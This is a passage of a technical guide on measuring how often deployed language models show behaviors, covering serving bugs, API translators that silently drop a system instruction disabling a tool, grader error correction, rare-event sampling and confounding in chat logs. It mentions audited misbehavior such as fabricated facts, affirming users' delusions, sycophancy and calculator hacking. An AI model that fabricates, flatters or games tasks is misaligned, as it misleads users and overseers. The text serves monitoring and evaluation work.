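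A fault of this kind can leave a behavior's overall prevalence almost unchanged. Suppose a behavior occurs in 2% of normal replies and 10% of misrouted ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests raises overall prevalence only from 2% to 2.06%, while misrouting 16% raises it to 3.28%. On a chart, the problem would appear to begin on August 29, more than three weeks after it actually began.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. A longer conversation has more chances to be misrouted and then tends to stay on the wrong server, so average quality would decline with length, just as it does when models build on their own early mistakes.

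The other two bugs began around August 25 and affected how servers chose each token. One, on Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies. The other, in the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for those chips, sometimes discarded the most probable token. Whether that happened depended on details such as which operations ran before and after and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

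Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on each, so users' reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match reports to recent infrastructure changes.

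Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and runs them continuously on production systems. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought this approach relied too heavily on evaluations and pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. A unit test can catch a discarded top token with certainty, whereas an evaluation of whole answers has to detect its effect amid a lot of noise.

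### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, each affecting different sessions on different dates. The API and the servers that run the model were working correctly.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Sessions affected | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those using the default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
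| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those idle for more than an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | Those with the new system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug came from a change meant to save money. Anthropic caches recently processed text so that the next request in a session costs less, and clears it after a period of inactivity. A user returning after an hour would need the whole conversation processed again anyway, so Anthropic decided to drop old reasoning from the request once at that point. Instead, the code dropped all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the code dropped even the current turn's reasoning, which helps explain the odd tool choices some users reported.

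A chart by hour of day might have shown this bug as a daily pattern. People often return to a session after lunch or the next morning, so affected sessions would probably cluster at those times. Cache misses on the servers were more direct evidence. Removing reasoning changed the text of each request, so it no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

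Code reviews, automated tests and internal use failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The brevity instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests before release had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the instruction. Among many evaluations, one could fall by 3% by chance, and Anthropic did not publish the number of runs. The matching drop in two models makes chance less likely, but the figure doesn't measure how much quality users lost on their own tasks.

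Users' own records can also reveal such changes. According to the blog cozypet, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, examined 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing more than 234,000 tool calls and found a decline from her earlier baseline. Differences between users can't explain the decline because she compared her results with her own past work, though her projects could also have become harder.

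### Information lost between APIs

A request can also lose information before it reaches the provider. Developers who want to switch between models often use software that translates requests from one company's API format to another's. In *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran artificial requests through six versions of such software and built a checker to compare each request before and after translation. In 127 of the 685 completed translations (18.5%), the software gave no warning but changed information about the prompt, the speakers' roles or the tools that the new format could have preserved. They chose the requests to cover many different cases, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such changes occur in real traffic.

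In one experiment, a program inserted a system instruction partway through a conversation, saying that a command-line tool was now disabled and the model must refuse to use it. The user then asked the model to delete a file. One translator removed the instruction without warning. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused in all 11 cases with the instruction present and in none without it. Another translator, LiteLLM, kept the wording but passed it on as a user message, which models may give less authority. This had less effect, with refusals disappearing in only one of the six tested combinations of model and placement.

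The model appears to have disobeyed in the developer's log, which contains the instruction disabling the tool, but its reply looks normal in the provider's log, which contains only the translated request without that instruction. An analyst at the provider might notice only that customers using one translation library have unusually error-prone agents, and wrongly blame the customers.

The translators' own tests often fail to catch changes to requests. In the four best-tested projects, Liu and colleagues identified 41 kinds of change, and existing tests treated the altered output as correct for 26 of them. The team reported 26 problems to the software's maintainers, who have fixed seven.

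### Telling a fault from learned behavior

The easiest way to distinguish a learned reaction from an effect of the serving software is to check when it starts and stops. If the weights have not changed, a learned reaction to long pauses should be present from the model's first day to its last. A difference between idle and uninterrupted sessions that appeared on March 26 and vanished on April 10 would suggest a software cause. To check for one, the analyst needs a dated list of every change to routing, prompts, caching and default settings. A sudden start doesn't prove a software fault, because a learned reaction can also begin suddenly when its trigger, such as a new year in the date line, first appears in traffic.

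Comparing servers and products also helps, because a learned shift should be about equally large wherever the same model receives the same text. Anthropic's routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, but never more than 0.18% of those made through Amazon's Bedrock service. With sticky routing, one routing error can produce dozens of bad replies that are not independent evidence, so the analyst should compare whole conversations rather than individual requests.

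Costs and response times can reveal faults that don't show in the model's text. After its own caching incident, LiteLLM set up a weekly test that runs sessions resembling Claude Code's and fails if errors, cache use, response time or spending fall outside their usual range. This kind of test would probably have caught the Claude Code bug if it left a session idle for more than an hour.

If these checks are inconclusive, the analyst can rerun the suspect conversations. Amazon Web Services advises engineers to first rule out random variation by making the model always choose its most probable token, and to compare sampling settings with those of a reference system. The analyst then runs two versions of each request, the one the model received and the one the product should have sent, on both the production system and a server known to work correctly.

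| Where the behavior appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only with the received request, on either server | Software removed or altered part of the context |
| Only on the production server, with either request | A fault in computing or choosing the reply |
| On both servers, with both requests | Learned behavior, including a reaction to the provider's own prompt |

The Claude Code bug belongs in the first row and Anthropic's compiler bug in the second. The comparison works only if the provider logs requests after all trimming and translation. If a fault is intermittent, one clean rerun is weak evidence. The instruction to write less would fall in the third row, and isolating it would still require removing lines from the prompt one by one, as Anthropic did.

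Continuous tests on production systems can catch faults that nobody suspects, but they need many replies. If scores vary as much as they did in Tschisgale and Wulff's study, detecting a drop of 0.03 points with 80% reliability takes about 1,200 replies before the change and another 1,200 after it. At their rate of 80 replies a day, collecting each set would take 15 days, but Anthropic's instruction to write less was in use for only four days.

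## Turning logged conversations into measured rates

Logged conversations have no answer key, unlike tests that a program can score. Before anyone can compare how common a behavior is at turn 3 and turn 300, each sampled reply needs a label for whether it shows that behavior. People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so the labels usually come from an automated grader that follows written instructions. If the grader makes more mistakes on long conversations than on short ones, the difference in errors will look like a shift in the model under study.

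### Defining the behavior and freezing the instructions

A useful definition of a behavior is narrow enough that two people reading the same reply would usually agree on whether it counts. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic. A reply falls in their mental health category, for example, if it "mirrors, reinforces, or escalates" delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Instructions for such a category also need to specify how to label hard cases, such as a reply that continues a user's novel about a paranoid detective.

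A category's definition determines what the grader needs to see. For example, the "fabricated facts" category covers information that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise, so a grader needs to see the reasoning as well as the reply to apply it.

The unit that graders label also affects the measured rate. OpenAI's graders labeled only the final assistant turn of each sampled conversation. If they had labeled whole conversations, a 300-turn chat would have had a hundred times as many chances to contain a lapse as a 3-turn chat, and the flagged share would have risen with length even if every reply carried the same risk. Labeling single turns let the team express GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 replies, such as 3.7 for self-harm and 322.3 for fabricated facts.

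Once the grader's instructions work, the analyst should freeze them, because an edit can change the kind of mistakes the grader makes with little change in its overall accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared several prompts for judging whether answers were correct. Accuracy was 96.6% with a basic prompt and 96.0% with a much longer one, but the share of errors in which the grader accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. The number of correct answers it rejected rose from about 76 to 226. On a chart of rejected answers over time, a switch between these prompts would look like a change in the model.

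A new version of the grader model can have the same effect, so the analyst should also keep the version fixed. If either has to change, the analyst can regrade a sample of old turns to see how much of any jump comes from the grader.

### Checking the grader against human labels

A grader's *sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share it flags of the turns that show the behavior. Its *false-positive rate* is the share it flags of the turns that don't. *Precision* is the share of flagged turns that show the behavior, and it depends on how common the behavior is as well as on the grader.

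To estimate these figures, people carefully label a *gold set* of examples as the answer key. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a reviewer labeled 1,200 incidents involving language models. The reviewer recorded a judgment from the text alone, then looked at three models' votes and made a final decision. This order makes it harder for the votes to anchor the reviewer.

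A gold set also has to resemble the traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest launches a metric only after the grader's estimate comes close enough to one based on majority votes among three human labels. After launch, people recheck a random part of each day's sample. These items come from the same sampling scheme as the measurement, so the grader's error rates on them apply to it, which might not be true of error rates on examples picked for convenience.

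For rare behaviors, false positives distort the measured rate much more than misses do. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are mistakes. Missing 10% of the real cases would lower the measured rate by only a tenth. The mental health category in GPT-5.4's traffic had a measured rate of 5.2 per 100,000 turns. A grader that wrongly flagged one clean turn in 20,000 would produce nearly that rate even if there were no real cases.

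An ordinary gold set is too small to rule out such a low false-positive rate. If a grader makes no false positives on 1,200 clean turns, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.25%, by the rule of thumb that the upper 95% limit is three divided by the sample size. Having people read a sample of the flagged turns is more practical and measures precision directly.

### How grader error creates a false shift

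Let r be the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The grader flags a share s of the real cases and a share f of the rest, so

measured rate = s·r + f·(1 − r).

Suppose the model shows a behavior in 1% of replies at every conversation length, and the grader catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags 0.5% of clean turns after short prefixes and 2% after long ones. The higher false-positive rate is plausible because long conversations tend to contain more alarming text that the grader can misclassify. The measured rates are then about 1.3% and 2.8%, so the behavior appears to double with length even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

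Solving the equation for r gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from work on medical screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

The correction works only with the right error rates for each length. The bottom row of the table shows the result of using the average false-positive rate, 1.25%, for both groups.

| | Short prefixes | Long prefixes |
|---|---|---|
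| True rate | 1% | 1% |
| Measured rate | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Corrected with each length's own f | 1% | 1% |
| Corrected with the average f | 0.06% | 1.9% |

With the shared figure, an apparent doubling becomes a 34-fold increase, so the correction has made the false shift worse.

This can happen with real graders. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models mark answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions. He summarized each judge's quality as J, which equals s − f and is zero for a judge no better than chance. For one judge, Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, one estimated difference was confidently negative although the true difference was positive. The same arithmetic applies when comparing conversation lengths instead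 of models. Because the correction divides by J, a given mismatch in error rates produces a larger error when J is smaller.

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty belongs in the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, where p is the measured rate, it is

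[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + r²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Here n is the number of turns the grader labels, m₀ is the number of human-labeled turns without the behavior (clean turns), and m₁ is the number with it. When r is small, the m₀ term dominates, so most of the human labels should go to clean turns. With 1,000 clean turns from the long group above, the 95% interval is 1% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, no matter how many turns the grader labels. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.25 points would take more than 19,000 clean turns.

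The analyst can get a much more precise estimate by having people label flagged and unflagged turns separately. Their labels are used to estimate what share of each kind shows the behavior, and the grader's counts give the number of turns of each kind. In the long group, labeling 500 flagged and 2,000 unflagged turns would be enough for an interval of about 0.22 points.

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Lee and colleagues favor Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the gold set has a different mix of cases from the traffic, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler found that PPI++, which adjusts human labels from the group under study, was steadier when error rates differed. The grader's error rates may differ between long and short conversations, so the analyst needs human labels at each length with either method.

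Correcting the measured rate for grader errors adds noise, so it isn't always worthwhile. Pinterest reports the uncorrected figure until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or until the gap between grader and human labels nears the smallest change the metric should detect.

### How graders handle long inputs

Recent studies disagree on whether graders get worse as inputs grow. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested graders on choosing the better of two replies to a long context. The small model Kev-4B was right 78.0% of the time at 4,000 tokens, about 20 points less often at 8,000, and only 44.4% of the time at 64,000, though only nine items were that long. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at all lengths. A provider that picks a small grader to save money may therefore introduce an error that grows with input length.

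Accuracy rose with transcript length in *ObjexMT* (2025), where six models had to identify a user's hidden goal in a conversation designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. GPT-4.1 identified the goal correctly in 22% of the shortest transcripts and 81% of the longest. However, the longest group started at only 4,000 characters, a small fraction of a 300-turn chat, and the extra text contained clues to the answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell with output length on three of the datasets, but not on the other three.

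These studies measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether false positives or misses changed. They also don't cover conversations of hundreds of turns, so the analyst has to measure both error rates on their own long conversations. The grader is a language model too, and after reading 300 turns in which an assistant affirms a delusion, it may be more inclined to accept the next affirmation. Its sensitivity would then fall as conversations get longer, and a real shift would look smaller than it is.

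Some inputs are too long for the judge to read in full. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), judges were less accurate on examples that had to be cut to fit their context windows. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the service running one judge rejected 72 of 243 items as too long. If software drops rejected turns without recording them, the measured rate for long conversations covers only the shorter of those conversations.

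One remedy is to give the grader only the last few turns, so that every input has a similar length. But this may leave out an instruction at turn 1 that makes the reply at turn 300 a violation. *To Jev or Not to Jev* recommends retrieving the relevant passages first when using a small judge. Grading the gold set with both the full and the shortened inputs would show whether shortening them reduces accuracy too much.

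### How many turns a comparison needs

Suppose the true rates are p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent turns. Telling 1% from 1.5% takes about 7,700 turns per group. Telling 10 from 20 per 100,000 takes about 235,000, although the rate doubles. Even samples that large would contain only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

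Those figures assume a perfect grader. With 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, true rates of 1% and 1.5% become measured rates of 2.8% and 3.2%. The measured gap is smaller and noisier, so each group needs nearly 30,000 turns, even if the analyst knows the error rates exactly. An analyst who tests many behaviors at once needs a stricter significance level, and so even more turns.

Dobi and colleagues report that 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day are enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between two weekly averages. They treat such figures as best cases because errors on different days are often correlated. If every pair of daily estimates had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of a weekly average would be 2.8 times as large as with independent days.

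### Turns from the same conversation

Turns from one conversation share a user, a topic and a history, and models often build on their own earlier mistakes. A second bad reply in the same chat therefore provides less information than a bad reply in another one. If the analyst takes m turns from each conversation and their labels have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate grows by the *design effect*:

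1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, which raises the required sample from the 7,700 turns above to about 22,300. With 200 turns per conversation and the same correlation, the design effect is 20.9. A sample of 7,700 such turns would come from only 39 conversations and give about as much information as 370 independent turns. An analyst who ignores this correlation will be most overconfident about the late turns, which are the ones of interest.

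The simplest solution is to take one turn from each conversation. A turn in a 300-turn chat is then much less likely to be selected than one in a 3-turn chat, so the analyst must weight each sampled turn by the number of turns in its conversation to recover prevalence per turn. One person may also have hundreds of conversations.

To allow for this, the analyst can use a bootstrap, drawing users at random with replacement, keeping all of each user's sampled turns, and recalculating the difference between groups. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Redrawing individual turns instead would make the interval too narrow.

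### The smallest rate an audit can rule out

When the analyst doesn't know what to look for, a single case may not be enough for anyone to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new type of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The *detectable-incidence threshold* θ* is the smallest prevalence for which

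P(fewer than 10 cases in N turns) ≤ 0.05/10.

For about 700,000 turns, θ* is 0.0029%. That rate would produce about 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type, so OpenAI could conclude that none occurred in more than 0.0029% of turns.

The conclusion holds only if the audit catches every type of behavior that has ten cases. OpenAI's only evidence for this is calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior that the audit would have found before release. If auditors recognized only half of the cases they saw, the threshold would double to about 0.0057%.

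The threshold also applies to the whole sample. A context that makes up 1% of traffic would contribute only 7,000 turns, and the threshold for those turns alone is about 0.29%. A behavior that appeared in 0.1% of them would produce about seven cases, and the audit could easily miss it.

If the behavior already has a grader, the limit is much lower. Finding no cases in 700,000 turns would put the upper 95% limit near 0.0004%, assuming the grader misses none. To compare groups where one has no cases, Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K cases in N turns with (K + ½)/(N + 1) so that ratios remain finite. This can mislead when group sizes differ. With no cases in either group, 1,000 long-conversation turns would get a smoothed rate of 0.05% and 100,000 short-conversation turns would get 0.0005%. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from the sample sizes.

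### Finding rare cases with fewer labels

When a behavior is rare, almost every turn in a random sample will be free of it. To find more cases, the analyst can score every turn for risk with a lightweight classifier, sample more heavily from the high scores, and then weight the labels to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 turns score as high-risk. The analyst labels 1,000 of these and finds 200 cases, then labels 1,000 of the other 98,000 and finds one. Each high-risk label represents 2 turns and each of the others represents 98, so the estimated rate is

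(200 × 2 + 1 × 98) / 100,000 = 0.498%.

Without weighting, the share would have been about 10%. A random sample of 2,000 turns would have contained only about ten cases, compared with the 201 found here. But the single case among low-risk turns accounts for a fifth of the weighted estimate, and a second one would have raised the rate to nearly 0.6%.

Pinterest's system works this way, giving each item its own selection probability and weighting each sampled item by the inverse of that probability. Every item must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will miss whatever the classifier can't recognize. In three policy areas, targeting made violations 6.0 to 11.4 times as common in the sample.

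Dobi and colleagues also tested how strongly to favor high scores. In simulations, sampling in proportion to views times the risk score made intervals about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Using the fourth power of the score made them 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-score items carried very large weights. When they made the classifier worse, the estimates remained nearly unbiased and the intervals widened by up to 63%. A classifier that works poorly on long conversations will therefore make estimates less precise without creating a false shift.

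OpenAI's related method, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), combines simple logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. As the name suggests, labels from one round can help choose the conversations for the next. Unless the analyst records each conversation's chance of selection in every round, these labels provide examples of a behavior but can't be used to calculate its rate.

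Other methods look for rare replies to a given prompt instead of rare cases in the logs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes how to shift computation during generation toward the partial replies most informative about the rare event. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more common by blending a model's predictions with those of another version of it, then estimates the original rate. Weighting the blended samples was more accurate when failures took a single form, but it was sometimes far off when they took several, because blending didn't always reproduce them all. Both methods need access to the model, and their results apply only to the prompts tested, so estimating prevalence still requires a representative or properly weighted sample of conversations.

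## Estimating the effect of context from logs

Once a grader labels short and long conversations about equally well, an analyst can compare how often a behavior occurs with and without some feature of the context. But the raw difference also reflects who the users are and what they ask for. Several statistical methods for causal inference can correct for this, though each depends on assumptions that the logs can't fully confirm.

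### Two false shifts

Suppose a model shows some behavior in 1% of its replies in coding chats and 6% of its replies in emotional support chats, regardless of chat length. Suppose also that most short chats are about coding and most long ones are about emotional support.

| | Share coding (1% rate) | Share support (6% rate) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 90% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Long chats | 40% | 60% | 4.0% |

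Overall, the behavior is 2.5 percentage points more common in long chats than in short ones, even though length has no effect on it. The mix of topics explains the whole gap, because support chats' share is 50 points higher among long chats and the behavior is 5 points more common in support chats than in other chats (0.50 × 5 = 2.5). Topic is a *confounder* here because it influences both a chat's length and the behavior.

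A false shift can also arise among chats on a single topic, through *survival selection*. Suppose half of the chats show the behavior in 10% of replies and the other half in 2%, at every turn. The overall rate at turn 1 is 6%. If 30% of the first group but only 10% of the second reach turn 50, three-quarters of the chats still running belong to the first group. The overall rate at turn 50 is then 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%, even though the rate did not change in any chat.

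The selection effect requires that chats differ persistently and that these differences correlate with how long users stay. There is evidence for both. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with a language model writing the user's messages. When the first reply violated a requirement, about 68% of replies at each later turn did too. After a clean first reply, the rate was 25.6% at turn 2 and 31.5% at turn 4. The steady 68% fits with some conversations being more prone to violations, but a model that copied its own first mistake could produce the same pattern.

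*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The paper leaves open whether such messages kept people talking or resulted from heavy use. In either case, romantic messages would be overrepresented in a sample of late turns.

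Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, to measure whether users leave after a model declines their first request. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

Suppose half of all chats have a refusal rate of 10% and half have 2%, and users continue after 85% of refusals and 95% of other replies. By turn 50, the first group would make up 40% of the remaining chats, and the overall refusal rate would fall from 6% to 5.2% even though neither group's rate had changed. An analyst might mistake this for the model becoming more compliant as a conversation goes on. Kireyev measured only how users responded to the first reply, and this example assumes an effect of the same size at every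 turn.

The problem remains even when chats are randomly assigned at the start. Suppose a provider gives a random half of new chats a system prompt that doesn't change the behavior but makes both groups in the earlier example equally likely to reach turn 50. The rate at turn 50 would be 6% with the new prompt and 8% with the old one, so the new prompt would appear to reduce the behavior. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes the same problem in clinical trials, where treatment becomes related to other risk factors once an analysis keeps only patients who have survived to a given time. According to *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, the epidemiologist Hernán argued that a harmful treatment could even look protective late in a study.

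The 8% figure correctly measures how often people at turn 50 encounter the behavior, but it is wrong as an estimate of how 50 turns affect a conversation.

### Choosing the estimand

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) defines nine estimands for political experiments in which people talk with a chatbot and then report their attitudes. Fresh and Shin note that treating features of the conversation itself as outcomes would require extending their framework. The right-hand column below adapts six of their estimands to a model's replies.

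| Estimand | What changes in the political experiment | Version for a model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The system that talks with the person | Prevalence under a new system prompt, across whole conversations |
| Opening message | How the chatbot begins | Behavior at turn 50 after a different first reply |
| Message, given the history | One chatbot message after the same earlier exchange | Behavior in the next reply when one earlier message is different |
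| Feature | A property of the conversation, such as incivility | Behavior with and without a property of the prefix, such as a date line |
| Dosage | Accumulated exposure to that property | Behavior after 20 flattering replies instead of 5 |
| Message, given a type of history | One message, among similar conversations | The effect of a changed message among, say, coding chats |

A new system prompt can affect the reply at turn 50 directly, because the model reads the prompt when it writes that reply, and indirectly, because different earlier replies may have changed what the user said. The quantity Δ compares the same prefix with and without a feature, so it includes only the direct effect. An analyst trying to learn what the model reacts to needs Δ. The policy estimand includes both effects, and an engineer needs it to decide whether to release the prompt.

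The definition of the estimand must also include a population. If length raised the rate by 4 points in support chats and had no effect in coding chats, and support chats made up 60% of long chats and 10% of short ones, the average effect of length would be 2.4 points for the topic mix in long chats and 0.4 points for the mix in short chats. Both averages leave out users who keep their data out of the logs, such as the ChatGPT users whom Williams and colleagues excluded because they had opted out.

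### What users can and cannot influence

In the political experiments, a person's traits affect the outcome by two routes:

- traits → conversation → attitude
- traits → attitude

Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both talk with a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation, while the troll insults the chatbot and the exchange escalates. They probably held different views of democratic institutions beforehand. Comparing the attitudes of people who had rude conversations with those of people who had polite ones would therefore mix the effect of rudeness with differences between the people, even if the researcher had assigned the chatbot's manner at random.

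A model's reply has a simpler diagram:

- traits → prefix → reply ← serving system

A user's grief can affect the reply only through the words, files or stored memory that the model receives. If the analyst holds the full prefix and the serving settings fixed, the user's hidden traits cannot affect the reply. This is an advantage over most studies of people, in which unmeasured traits are often the main worry.

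The advantage depends on complete records. If the log leaves out stored memory, information about the user can affect the reply without appearing in the log. The serving system can also affect the reply in ways the log doesn't show. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that OpenAI's router moves particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models. If a log recorded only "ChatGPT", distress would seem to change a model's behavior when it had changed which model replied. That switch is part of the effect of distress on the product's behavior, but researchers studying a fixed model would have to adjust for it.

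Holding the full prefix fixed also fixes its length, topic and tone, so the logs contain no variation in length to compare. The analyst has to decide which features to hold fixed and which to let vary with length. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "confounding features" for everything else in a text that influences the outcome. A 300-turn prefix probably contains more personal details, more emotion and more of the model's own mistakes than a short one. Some of these may be confounders, and others may be ways that length affects the outcome.

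In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of conversation length, holding constant how often earlier replies had shown the same behavior. Another 100 messages of history still raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about 4 points but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The regression did not separate the effect of length from the effects of topic and tone.

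For most purposes the analyst has to replace the prefix with a summary x, such as its topic, language and tone. Fresh and Shin show that, among prefixes with the same summary, the feature under study must then be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Hidden traits that the summary leaves out can still bias the estimate. For example, if the summary records the topic but not the user's distress, distress can still make long and short chats differ.

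### Standardization and matching

No published study appears to have applied the methods below to a provider's own logs with the model's reply as the outcome, although providers may do so internally. The closest studies use public chat logs, and most measure what users did.

*Standardization* calculates the rate separately for each value of the summary, then averages these rates using the same mix for both groups:

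r(c) = Σₓ P(x) · P(B | c, x).

In the first worked example, if short and long chats have the same total number of turns, 65% of all turns are about coding. The standardized rate is 0.65 × 1% + 0.35 × 6% = 2.75% for both lengths, so the false effect disappears.

Standardizing by topic assumes that within each topic, short and long chats are alike in everything else that affects the reply. This can easily be false when topics are broad. Suppose support chats consist of practical questions, where the behavior's rate is 2%, and crises, where it is 10%. If crises make up 25% of short support chats and 75% of long ones, the overall rate is 4% in short support chats and 8% in long ones. After standardizing by topic, this difference would still look like an effect of length, even though it comes entirely from the share of crises.

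Finer categories reduce this error but soon leave too few turns in each. *Matching* avoids fixed categories by pairing each turn that has the feature with a similar turn that doesn't. The quality of the pairs depends heavily on how similarity is defined. When Kireyev matched prompts only on a safety classifier's risk score, one pair combined a request for Python code "to destroy world" with a medical question about a facial nerve. Also requiring similar embeddings produced much closer pairs.

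Embeddings work better for a first message than for a long history, because many people send the same first message but almost no two people have the same 50-turn conversation. Kireyev limited the study to the first reply partly because histories diverge after it.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) matched replies from later in conversations to see whether users write more after a chatbot asks a curious question. The researchers required the same model family and broad topic, then chose the nearest match on variables such as turn number and the user's earlier questions. They acknowledge that hidden confounding remains. They also matched on total conversation length, which could hide part of the effect if it includes messages sent after the question, because a good question may lengthen the conversation. In general, an analyst should adjust only for things that happened before the feature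 being studied appeared.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Weighting tries to achieve the same balance without sorting turns into categories. The analyst estimates P(c | x), the probability that a turn with summary x has context c, and gives each turn the weight w = 1/P(c | x). The adjusted rate is

r(c) = Σ w·B / Σ w,

where B is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 otherwise.

With 1,000 turns each from short and long chats in the worked example, 400 of the 1,300 coding turns come from long chats. Each of these 400 gets a weight of 1,300/400 = 3.25, while each support turn from a long chat gets 700/600, or about 1.17. The weighted rate for long chats is 2.75%, the same as with standardization.

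The main assumption is again that x includes every confounder. When it doesn't, weighting can leave most of the bias in place, as a case with a known answer shows. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examined tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. Such tests often use only problems that the model solved correctly, and this selection raised the measured rate from 0.507 to about 0.58. The researchers tried to undo the selection by weighting problems by their number of reasoning steps. One version of the weights removed 23% of the gap, and a more flexible one removed 34%. The number of steps evidently captured only part of the difference between solved and unsolved problems.

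Weighting also loses precision when some probabilities are small. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the loss. In the worked example, the 1,000 short turns have an effective sample size of about 590, because each of the 100 short support turns has a weight of 7. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) warns that very uneven weights can also cause bias in small samples and make confidence intervals unreliable.

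A *doubly robust* estimate combines weighting with a model that predicts the behavior. It averages this quantity over all turns:

m₁(x) − m₀(x) + C·[B − m₁(x)]/e(x) − (1 − C)·[B − m₀(x)]/[1 − e(x)].

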